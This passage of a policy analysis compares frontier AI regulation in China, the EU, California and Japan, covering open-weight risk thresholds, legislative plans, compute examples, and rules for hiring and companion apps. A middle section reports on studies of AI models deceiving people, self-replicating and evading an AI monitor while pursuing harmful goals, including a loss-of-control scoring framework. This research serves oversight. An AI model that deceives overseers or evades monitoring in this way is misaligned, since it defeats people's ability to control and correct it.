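The precautions for the yellow zone mostly fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer identify or block the model's users. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models, so a level of capability that is acceptable in a model on the developer's servers may be unacceptable in one that anybody can download.

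They also want developers to attack their own models before release by fine-tuning them for harmful tasks and measuring the worst that a well-resourced team could get out of them. This is a much harder test than the one in China's national standard for generative AI, which examines the unmodified model's answers. It is also more realistic, since researchers have used fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples to undo leading methods for erasing dangerous knowledge from a model. Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to last longer because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned, although a user can still supply it in a prompt.

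Thresholds should also depend on how well society can defend itself. If hospitals have fixed their software and DNA suppliers screen their orders, a developer can safely release a more capable model. The reasoning is sound, but a model that anyone can download can also be used in countries with much weaker defences. The guide doesn't settle whose defences should count.

The amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models that match them need standardised tests, and models well below them need only lighter checks. This would spare small developers needless work. But a company whose models stayed well behind the best closed ones could avoid the intensive tests indefinitely, even as its models became much more dangerous. The guide partly addresses this by asking developers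 to review whether successive releases have together increased the risk.

The guide leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that openness makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. It promises to add loss of control if such evidence appears.

### What the tests found

A companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), evaluated leading models against these lines in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's minds.

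These results are old for a fast-moving field. Shanghai AI Laboratory updated the report in early 2026, reassessing five of the areas and adding harder cyberattack scenarios and more tests of agents.

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks frontier risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. At its launch in 2025, the platform covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had just moved to version 2.0, so changes in method may account for part of the rise.

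### A score for loss of control

The most ambitious Chinese attempt to measure loss of control came in November 2026, from researchers mostly at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrow from theories of crime, which explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. They score each model on three factors and multiply the results:

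LoC = M × C × E

M measures misaligned motives, such as self-preservation and power-seeking. C measures harmful capabilities, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously. E measures how well the model evades monitoring, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. Together the factors cover 13 aspects of behaviour, which the researchers tested with 29 tasks.

Because the three factors are multiplied, a model needs all of them to get a high score. Suppose two models both score 0.5 for motive and 0.8 for capability. If the first scores 0.1 for evasion, its total is 0.04. If the second scores 0.6, its total is 0.24, six times as high, although it is no more capable.

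The team calculated scores for 13 models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google. It then tested the models in 400 simulated cases in which they could pursue a harmful goal while another AI model monitored them. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the goal and the monitor missed it. The correlation between the models' overall scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was weaker for individual scenarios, at 0.57.

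Capability alone didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor. Alibaba's Qwen models had stronger misaligned motives when they reasoned at length before answering.

This is useful evidence against sorting models by capability or training compute alone, but 13 models is a small sample. The researchers also built each simulated scenario from the same aspects of behaviour they had scored, which probably made the scores look more predictive. Nobody knows whether the scores would predict a real loss of control. The study's monitor was GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and weaker monitors are easier to evade.

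*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another set of frontier-risk tests, led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. China therefore has several groups able to test for the dangers that its filing system does not cover.

### The industry alliance's commitments

In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body with close ties to the government, published a set of safety commitments. The 17 initial signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised, among other things, to set up teams to manage safety risks, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about how their models work.

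A newer version of the commitments goes a little further on frontier risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, signatories should assess more thoroughly how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. This may refer to catastrophic misuse, according to the paper. The wording is too vague to hold a company to, because it sets no threshold at which a signatory must delay a release.

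Zhipu, now Z.AI, made a more precise promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. The list seems to predate autumn 2026, and Z.AI has since helped to write the guide on open weights. But that guide is advice for the whole industry and doesn't commit Z.AI to withholding any particular model.

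The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in early 2025, is China's nearest equivalent to the AI safety institutes in Britain and Japan. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. It has government backing and connects existing universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. So far it has mattered most as a way for Chinese experts to take part in international discussions. It can't order a developer to submit a model for testing.

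### The state's own benchmarks

Two institutions under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are also developing tests, and they have chosen very different risks.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank, released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 in February 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the benchmark has a new category for frontier safety, covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's invitation to Chinese companies to register for the first batch of 2026 assessments. Participation is voluntary, so a company that suspects its model would do badly can choose not to register.

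The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre is developing the other benchmark and began recruiting companies and experts to help build it in July 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will combine automated attacks with human supervision to look for made-up answers, data leaks and ways around a model's safeguards.

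The centre plans to test for 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for generative AI also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark probably uses the same list. If so, it will help companies comply with the existing rules but have the same gaps on frontier risks as the standard.

### What developers did in autumn 2026

Chinese developers rarely published evidence about frontier risks until the second half of 2026, when this began to change. The clearest case is Tencent, which launched its Hy4 model on 4 November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the company published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities, risks and tests. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.

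Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data used to train Hy4, to reduce the risk of misuse, according to Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*. This fits the advice on open weights, since Tencent planned to publish Hy4's weights and users can't easily restore knowledge left out of training.

The launch also shows why outside tests matter. Tencent advertised Hy4's new ability to operate computers and said the model was moving to the next stage of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps develop better AI. Hy4 had already improved the infrastructure for training smaller models. The standards committee TC260 had warned about self-improving AI in its September framework, but no Chinese rule required Tencent to have anyone examine this ability before release.

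Thorbecke describes several other steps:

- DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to test whether V4 Pro could get out of human control.
- Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker at cyber tasks.
- Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 first, then released it step by step.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

DeepSeek's decision is notable because the company had a poor reputation for safety. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Thorbecke doesn't name DeepSeek's assessor or report the result, so it's hard to say how much the assessment proves. Huang and colleagues tested two older DeepSeek models, but not V4 Pro.

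According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through its API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

Alibaba's choice to keep a model closed is harder to interpret, because a closed model lets a company both monitor its users and charge them. A developer that takes the safer option for commercial reasons may stop when those reasons change.

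### How rare safety reports have been

These examples are unusual. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026, which found that developers published safety reports with only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31. From context, the figure seems to describe Chinese developers.

The column doesn't name the people who made the count or explain their method, and the result depends heavily on what they counted. A model released in eight sizes with one safety report could count as one release with a report, eight releases with a report, or one with a report and seven without. The total may also include many small models that couldn't do much harm, and it goes back to years when such reports were rare everywhere.

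The figure is therefore good evidence that publishing safety reports was unusual in China, but weak evidence of how often the most dangerous models lacked one. It also predates Tencent's system card. Because it covers almost six years, even a big improvement would barely change it, so the share of leading models with a report in the past six months would be more informative.

Published reports are also an imperfect measure of safety work, because a Chinese company may test a model and show the results only to officials. But outsiders can't check private tests, and there is reason to want them checked. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

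### Whether any of this creates a frontier tier

The Shanghai framework and its companion guide nearly meet the two-part test for a frontier tier. The guide defines its class by capability, as open-weight general-purpose models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the current frontier. It also gives their developers advice, which counts as a duty under the test. The two texts fail because they aren't official. A research institute, a social enterprise and a company wrote them, and no ministry, regulator or standards committee has adopted them.

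The AIIA commitments also don't amount to an official risk tier, because they are promises by companies, and they don't define a class of frontier models. The benchmarks from the ministry's two institutions are arguably more official, but they only measure models, and neither requires a developer to take part or to act on a bad result.

Japan's voluntary frontier tier is not much stricter than the Shanghai framework, and is in some ways vaguer. It counts as a tier because ministries put the Hiroshima Process code in their own guidelines. TC260 could similarly give China an official, voluntary frontier tier without a new law by issuing the framework's red and yellow lines as a practice guide.

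Official adoption would matter more in China than in Japan, because developers would expect the Cyberspace Administration of China to look for the test results in their filings. The main pressures on developers now are reputation, foreign customers and informal contacts with officials. These have produced some good work in a few months, mostly at large companies with a lot to lose, but a developer under pressure from a rival can still release its model weights without running any of the tests described here.

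## China's planned AI legislation and what it signals

Chinese developers can skip these tests unless a binding rule requires them, and the obvious place for such a rule is the national AI law that the government first promised in 2023. No official body had published a draft as of early December 2026, so evidence about what the law might contain comes from official plans, a few speeches and drafts written by academics.

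### The law's uneven progress since 2023

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law. *Forum* (2023), a discussion hosted by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, dates the announcement to a few months after ChatGPT became famous.

In 2025 the single named law was no longer on the agenda, and officials referred more loosely to AI legislation. A scholar quoted by Geopolitechs said this did not make the subject less important or urgent. On this account, the new wording left room for a general AI law with others under it for data, algorithms and particular industries. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* gives this view some support, reporting that the National People's Congress's plans for both 2025 and 2026 include AI legislation.

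Official statements in early 2026 were cautious. In March, the Congress's Standing Committee, which passes most Chinese laws, promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to the newspaper 环球时报 (2026). Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong said the government would accelerate this research, as Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reports.

On 11 May the State Council and the Standing Committee published their 2026 legislative plans. The State Council plans to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI, and laws on related matters such as data, computing power and supply-chain security, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

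The Standing Committee's plan, 全国人大常委会 (2026), is less ambitious. It lists AI among the "preparatory" projects, not among the 15 bills for continued review or the 19 for a first review. Within the preparatory projects, AI comes after 22 named laws on subjects such as blood donation, tourism and flood control, and is the last of four general fields for which the plan names no specific law. Under the plan, the responsible bodies should do their research and drafting promptly, and the committee will schedule a review if circumstances allow.

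The same plan lets the committee bypass this queue for laws needed to carry out the Communist Party leadership's decisions on matters such as national security and "new quality productive forces", an official term for growth driven by advanced technology. AI plausibly fits both categories, so an AI law could still move up suddenly despite its low position.

Other officials have since sounded more urgent. On 31 July, Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to speed up the "Artificial Intelligence Law", using the original name again. According to the technology site IT之家 (2026), he also praised Chinese companies for releasing models with around a trillion parameters. The newspaper 新京报 (2026) reports that in October a national plan for digital development called for foundational legislation on AI, telecoms, cybercrime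 and online abuse.

### The NDRC's announcement of November 2026

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave more detail on the government's plans. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that Wang said China would speed up a "foundational and comprehensive" AI law. It would also improve legislation on important applications and on the data, computing power and algorithms that all AI depends on. Safety standards and ethical guidelines would cover the whole life cycle of AI.

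Most of these promises have neither a text nor a date:

| What Wang promised | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A comprehensive AI law | No official draft or date |
| Better laws on data, computing power and algorithms | Wang named no bills and gave no dates |
| Laws for important applications | A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law covers self-driving cars; Wang gave no list of other applications |
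| Safety standards for the full life cycle | Some separate standards exist or are in draft; Wang gave no timetable for a complete set |

Wang was describing work for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, so even an accelerated law could be years away. The day after his announcement, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

The promised life-cycle standards could matter for frontier models. Filing comes too late for a model that a company has already used internally or published for download. Life-cycle standards could require tests during training and before either step. Wang didn't say they would, and a standard could cover the whole life of a medical chatbot without mentioning frontier models.

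Wang also wanted developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. California and the EU require similar reporting for the most powerful models, but Wang was speaking about AI companies in general. He described disclosure and reporting as something the government would encourage, and he did not mention penalties.

Much of the rest of his answer was about making rules easier to comply with. The government would review them regularly, allow reasonable transition periods and support "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. Each sandbox would have procedures for entry, testing and exit, and a plan for containing any harm. A sandbox could suit a hospital testing a diagnostic tool on a few wards, but it would be harder to contain a model whose weights the developer intended to publish.

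### How much a comprehensive law might leave open

Wang said the legislation would provide the "four beams and eight pillars" of AI law, a Chinese expression for the main supports of a building. The comprehensive law may therefore set out institutions and principles and leave most technical requirements to regulators.

Some Chinese legal scholars favour this approach. Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told *Legal Daily* in July that the law should focus on a general framework. He thinks it should direct the industry's attention to important social values and make clear who decides each question and by what procedure.

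A law of this kind might introduce a frontier tier through a single clause authorising a ministry to define one. The clause would be easy to overlook but could matter a great deal, because the ministry could then update the definition without returning to the legislature. But a framework law can also require little of developers, as Japan's AI Promotion Act does.

### The Academy's model law

Academics have been more specific than officials. In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, published a model AI law, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). The model law is not a government draft. The team, led by internet law specialist Zhou Hui, offered it as a reference for legislative work and planned to revise it.

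The draft's main tool is a "negative list". A company would need a government permit to develop or release any kind of AI on the list, but not for other AI. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in DigiChina's forum, sees some resemblance to the EU's differentiated approach, but points out that the draft doesn't specify how regulators would compile the list.

That omission leaves open the most important question, which is whether permits would apply to uses of AI or to models. If regulators listed AI that controls power stations, a company would need a permit for that use, however simple its model was. A developer would need a permit for the model itself, perhaps before training it, if the list covered models capable of carrying out advanced cyberattacks. That would create a stricter frontier tier than the EU's or California's, since neither requires a permit to develop a model.

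The model law also deals with foundation models directly. Under Article 43, an independent body made up mainly of outsiders would produce a yearly "social responsibility report" on them. Articles 25 and 50 call for human control of AI through oversight and technical measures, including when a system acts autonomously.

If an official body adopted Article 43, China would have a general-purpose tier, because the article adds duties for a broad class of models. This wouldn't be a frontier tier, because the draft doesn't define foundation models and, as the term is usually understood, a small, outdated model could qualify if people could adapt it to many tasks. A yearly report would also be a poor safeguard against a dangerous release, which could happen eleven months before the next report was due.

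### The 2024 scholars' draft

Another group of scholars published its own proposal in 2024, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. It isn't a government draft either. AGORA lists it as an unenacted draft with special attention to "critical AI".

Some of the draft's provisions would apply to every developer and provider. In CSET's translation, Article 9 would require them to assess and explain the safety risks of their products, and to set up human supervision and audits. Article 10 aims to build the industry by having the state guide the supply of computing power and support open platforms for public data. The draft also encourages developers to design products that are hard to use for illegal purposes.

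The "critical AI" category matters for a frontier tier only if it covers models as well as uses. A definition that included foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use would meet this condition. A definition limited to AI in settings such as power grids would be closer to the EU's high-risk category. One category could also cover both, but the law would still need separate duties for each, because a hospital using a triage tool has to catch wrong answers about patients, while a frontier developer has to find out what a criminal could do with its model.

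### How much the scholars' drafts predict

Chinese academics broadly agree that the country should proceed with an AI law, but they disagree about what to put in it. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (杨, 张, 周 and colleagues, 2024), a collection of short papers by scholars including drafters of both proposals, opens with a note in which the editors say that the law's aims, structure and specific rules remain highly controversial. By then, the Academy's team had produced version 2.0 of its model law. In October 2026, scholars at Zhejiang University published another proposal.

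Such drafts may bear little resemblance to the final law, as happened with privacy law. At a government office's request, scholars at the Academy drafted a personal information law in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. When officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text survived in the law that took effect in 2021.

AI is changing faster than privacy did. For example, the Academy's 2023 draft predates the agents that now worry Chinese regulators. The proposals indicate that influential lawyers have considered extra duties for powerful models and found them compatible with Chinese law, but they are weak evidence that officials will adopt those duties.

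### Signs that China is moving towards a frontier tier

China's leaders now talk openly about losing control of AI, which suggests they may eventually regulate the models most likely to cause it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. He also called for close attention to AI's inherent and derivative risks, terms that match two of the categories in China's AI safety framework.

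The framework's warnings had been getting stronger. The 2024 version said it could not rule out that AI would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website explained that a new principle about preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

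These concerns are hard to address by regulating applications alone. If a model might suddenly become much more capable during training, the developer has to watch for this before anyone has built a product. Officials who take this risk seriously have a reason to put duties on developers. AI safety incidents in 2026 may have strengthened that reason. Wang told the November press conference that several had occurred around the world that year, and that a Chinese model had helped to deal with an international one (新浪财经, 2026).

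However, a government can support human control without creating a frontier tier, as the May guidelines on agents do. Some of the official alarm is also about foreign models. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Requiring Chinese developers to test their models wouldn't protect a Chinese power company from an attack that used a foreign model. Chen's warning might instead lead to more spending on defence, or to more support for powerful Chinese models that can find weaknesses first. Wang responded to the year's incidents by calling for countries to develop safety standards together and warn each other about vulnerabilities.

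An official draft would confirm that China was moving towards a tier if it defined a class of models by capability, generality or training compute and gave their developers extra duties. The strongest evidence would be a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it internally or publishing its weights, since existing rules don't require testing at either point.

This text could be a new set of measures on frontier models rather than the national AI law. The 2023 rules on generative AI took effect only four months after their first draft. New measures could move just as quickly, while the comprehensive law waited behind dozens of other bills.

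### Signs that China will keep regulating products

The existing official texts mostly point towards more rules for particular applications. The clearest recent example is the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee began to review in August 2026. It would allow a self-driving car on public roads only after the car passed a test of its ability to follow traffic rules and its owner registered it. *People's Daily* (2026) reports that manufacturers and importers would be responsible for traffic violations, would have to ensure the safety of the car, its data and its network connections, and would not be allowed to exaggerate what the automated driving system can do.

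The draft would also bar internet platforms from using algorithms to force or tacitly allow their workers to break traffic rules. A food-delivery company, for example, couldn't set delivery times that its riders could meet only by running red lights. Both provisions depend on what the AI does on the road, so a self-driving system would face the same test whether it ran on a small specialised model or a large general-purpose one.

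Wang also said at the November press conference, according to Yicai, that the government would write a guide to classifying AI applications by scenario as part of its campaign to spread AI through the economy. The draft grading standard already sorts applications partly by scenario, so officials seem comfortable with this method. The guide is mainly meant to promote AI, though, and may have little to do with safety.

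Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends the product-by-product approach in the same *Legal Daily* article that quotes Dai. He says China should first write rules for separate fields, and pass a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. His reasons are that:

- short, targeted rules have worked well so far
- industries use AI in very different ways, so a law that tried to cover everything might contain only vague principles
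- court cases and local experiments can show legislators what works

These are good arguments for cars and medical software, where the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. They are less convincing for frontier models. Legislators can learn from minor traffic accidents, but they may not want to wait for a model to escape its developer's control before they act. A dangerous ability such as finding weaknesses in software can also cause harm in every industry at once, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for it.

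Zhi suggests that over the next three to five years, legislators should move the existing rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental regulations into higher-ranking law. This would give the rules more legal weight without necessarily changing what the system classifies. For example, a statute could make it much riskier for a company to launch an unfiled chatbot but still not require tests for biological weapons risks.

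Research on earlier Chinese rules suggests this gradual approach is deliberate. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines self-driving cars and AI in finance, and finds that regulation typically moves from local pilot projects to national standards. A local pilot is harder to run for a frontier model, because anyone in the country can use the model once the developer publishes its weights.

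China would confirm that it was keeping to this approach if it passed a comprehensive law that graded applications, or told each ministry to grade those in its own field, and had no separate duties for powerful models. It would also confirm this if the internet regulator built a finished grading standard into its filing system and added no requirements for models themselves. Another rule for a single product, such as AI toys or household robots, would be much weaker evidence, because a government that was also preparing a frontier tier could easily issue such a rule.

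### Which direction is more likely

Over the next year or two, China seems more likely to add rules for particular products than to create a frontier tier. Officials have already drafted detailed provisions on applications, while the evidence for a frontier tier consists mainly of speeches, general warnings and unofficial proposals. China's leaders also want companies to build and spread AI quickly, and product rules interfere less with training new models.

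This could change after a serious incident. Japan went from a law without penalties to an outline of binding duties in eighteen months, largely because of worries about cyberattacks. Chinese regulators have more experience writing binding AI rules than Japan's had, and Chinese companies are used to filing their services with the state.

China could also combine the two approaches, as the EU does. If a draft law appears, its general principles will probably mention both human control and management by category and grade. Neither phrase would show which approach the law takes, since the 2023 measures on generative AI already call for categories and grades without defining them. The definitions and the list of developers' duties will be more informative.

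## The same models and applications under all four systems

China may eventually combine rules for models with rules for products, as the EU does. The four systems are easiest to compare by applying each to the same models and products, under the law as it stands in early December 2026.

Model A has 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Model B has 1.5 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. Both are dense models, so the standard formula gives their training compute:

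A: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

B: 6 × (1.5 × 10¹²) × (3 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Model A's training compute is almost five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half of California's threshold for frontier models. Model B took 5.6 times as much compute as Model A and is over both thresholds. This comparison assumes that a different company trained each model, that each company has $600 million in annual revenue and no larger model, and that both companies offer their models in all four places.

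### Models A and B in the EU and California

In the EU, the two companies have the same duties. Both models are general-purpose, and the law presumes that both pose systemic risk because they took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Each company therefore has the binding duties of the general-purpose and systemic-risk tiers, and could be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover ($18 million) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

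Model A may be easier to remove from the tier than model B. A's developer could argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models, which is plausible for a model of its size in late 2026. B's developer would probably find this harder to argue, but capability doesn't depend only on compute, and a well-trained A could outperform a badly trained B.

In California, SB 53 requires nothing of A's developer, because the model is below 10²⁶ operations. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

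Model A could still enter California's tier through later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because the law counts the computing used for these toward its threshold. It would need just over 5.2 × 10²⁵ further operations, slightly more than its original training took.

B's developer became a frontier developer when it began a training run it intended to take past 10²⁶ operations. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it has all of SB 53's duties, from publishing a safety framework to reporting incidents. SB 53 also prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. These duties are binding, and violations carry civil penalties.

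If B's developer had $400 million in revenue, it would still have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. But it wouldn't need a safety framework or face the law's civil penalties, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

Neither company has to hire an outside auditor. One new California law creates a voluntary scheme of government-credentialed auditors and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to have an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and "kill switches" that shut models down. The recommendations won't change the law by themselves, but they could lead to stricter duties for a company like B's developer.

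### Models A and B in Japan and China

Japan's binding law applies in the same way to A and B. The AI Promotion Act applies to both companies because they are in the AI business, and it has no fines for either.

The voluntary guidelines may apply differently to the two models. The Hiroshima Process code is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", and B fits that description better than A. But if A performed as well as the leading models, the code would be just as relevant to A's developer.

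The bill that a government panel outlined in November could turn this difference into a legal one, because it would put binding duties on providers of AI above a certain level of performance. A performance test might not separate the models the way California's threshold does. If A were better than B at finding weaknesses in software, the bill could cover A but not B.

In China, going from A to B also changes nothing, because the rules on AI services don't depend on training compute. If both companies open chatbots to the public, both must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the usual tests of the chatbots' answers have the same pass marks. The draft five-level grading standard wouldn't distinguish between the models either, because it grades applications.

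### Model B as an internal tool, a public chatbot and a download

How B's developer uses the model matters much more in China. Suppose the company first uses B only to write its own software. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt this use because the company isn't offering a service to the public, so it doesn't have to file. It must still obey data and privacy law, and may need an ethics review if the work poses ethical risks.

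The company then opens a chatbot based on B to anyone in mainland China. The model has not changed, but the company now has a binding duty to file because the service is open to the public and could influence public opinion. It also has binding duties to label AI-generated content and deal with illegal output.

Finally, the company publishes B's weights for anyone to download. The existing measures don't treat this as a service, so it doesn't require another filing. The rules still apply to the company's own chatbot and to any public chatbot that others build in China with the weights.

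The Chinese rules are therefore most demanding at the second step, although the third is the only one that the company can't reverse.

California's SB 53 follows the model more closely through the same three steps. Once the company uses the model internally, it has to give the state risk summaries. A developer deploys a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so launching the chatbot and releasing the weights both count as deployment. The company would have to publish its transparency report by the time it did the first of these. Giving B to an outside laboratory mainly for testing wouldn't count.

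The EU's duties also continue to apply after the developer releases the weights, because its exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. The EU imposes fewer duties at the first step. B's developer would have to notify the Commission once it knew that the model would pass the threshold, but most other duties wouldn't apply until it put B on the market, unless it used B internally in a way that was essential to a service or affected people's rights.

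### A tool that ranks job applicants

Now suppose a start-up uses B to build a recruitment tool, and a supermarket chain uses it to rank applicants for jobs.

The EU singles out this tool because of its purpose. The law firm Cooley lists systems used in employment decisions as high-risk. The start-up can't use the exemption for minor tasks, because ranking applicants involves profiling them. Its binding duties on data, testing and human oversight start only on 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. Until then, the main protections are in general law, such as rules against discrimination and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts important decisions made entirely by machines.

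California has several rules for such tools, all separate from SB 53. The state's anti-discrimination regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. According to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), employers must keep their records, including data from these systems, for at least four years. A puzzle game that reveals an applicant's disability may count as an unlawful medical inquiry. The regulations are binding and apply because an employer uses an automated system to make decisions about people.

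A second set of Californian rules, under the state's privacy law, covers businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Argento, Gordon and Ray explain in *California’s Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* that the rules generally bind only medium-sized and large for-profit employers, so they would probably cover the supermarket chain but not a corner shop.

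The chain could avoid the privacy rules by giving a person a real role in each decision. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information and have authority to change the decision. A manager who approved the top ten names without reading the applications wouldn't qualify. In the EU, a ranking tool would stay in the high-risk category even with a careful reviewer.

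California's newest law on automated decisions at work applies from July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the employee. These duties don't apply to hiring, so the law doesn't add a third set of hiring rules. The supermarket chain would have these duties if it used the tool to decide which cashiers to dismiss, but not which to recruit.

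Japan has no special rule for this tool. The chain must obey the general laws on discrimination, recruitment and privacy, which apply whether or not it uses AI. Under the voluntary guidelines for business, it should also tell applicants about the tool and have a human make the judgement.

China doesn't have a law on AI in recruitment either, but its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has binding rules on automated decisions in any field. Under Article 24, these decisions must be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. Article 55 requires an assessment of the effects on personal information before automated decision-making is used. A rejected applicant could probably use these rights, although the right to refuse wouldn't help if a manager made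 the final choice.

The 2023 measures on generative AI probably don't apply to the chain's use of the tool, even though B generates text, because the chain isn't offering a generative service to the public. A recruitment website that ranked candidates for employers might have to follow the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules would apply because of what the website did online, regardless of which model it used.

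### A companion chatbot

The same start-up also uses B to build an app that plays the part of a close friend.

China has the most direct binding rules for this product. They apply because the app imitates a person and offers emotional support, which fits the definition quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The start-up must limit addiction, respond to suicide risks, keep virtual partners away from minors and assess the app's safety. It will normally also need to file with regulators because the app is a public generative AI service.

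California singles out companion chatbots too. Its first law on them, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a reasonable user might think the chatbot is human, the operator must say that it isn't. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours to take a break if they know those users are minors. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

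A second law, signed on 10 September 2026, is much stricter about children. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children will have to:

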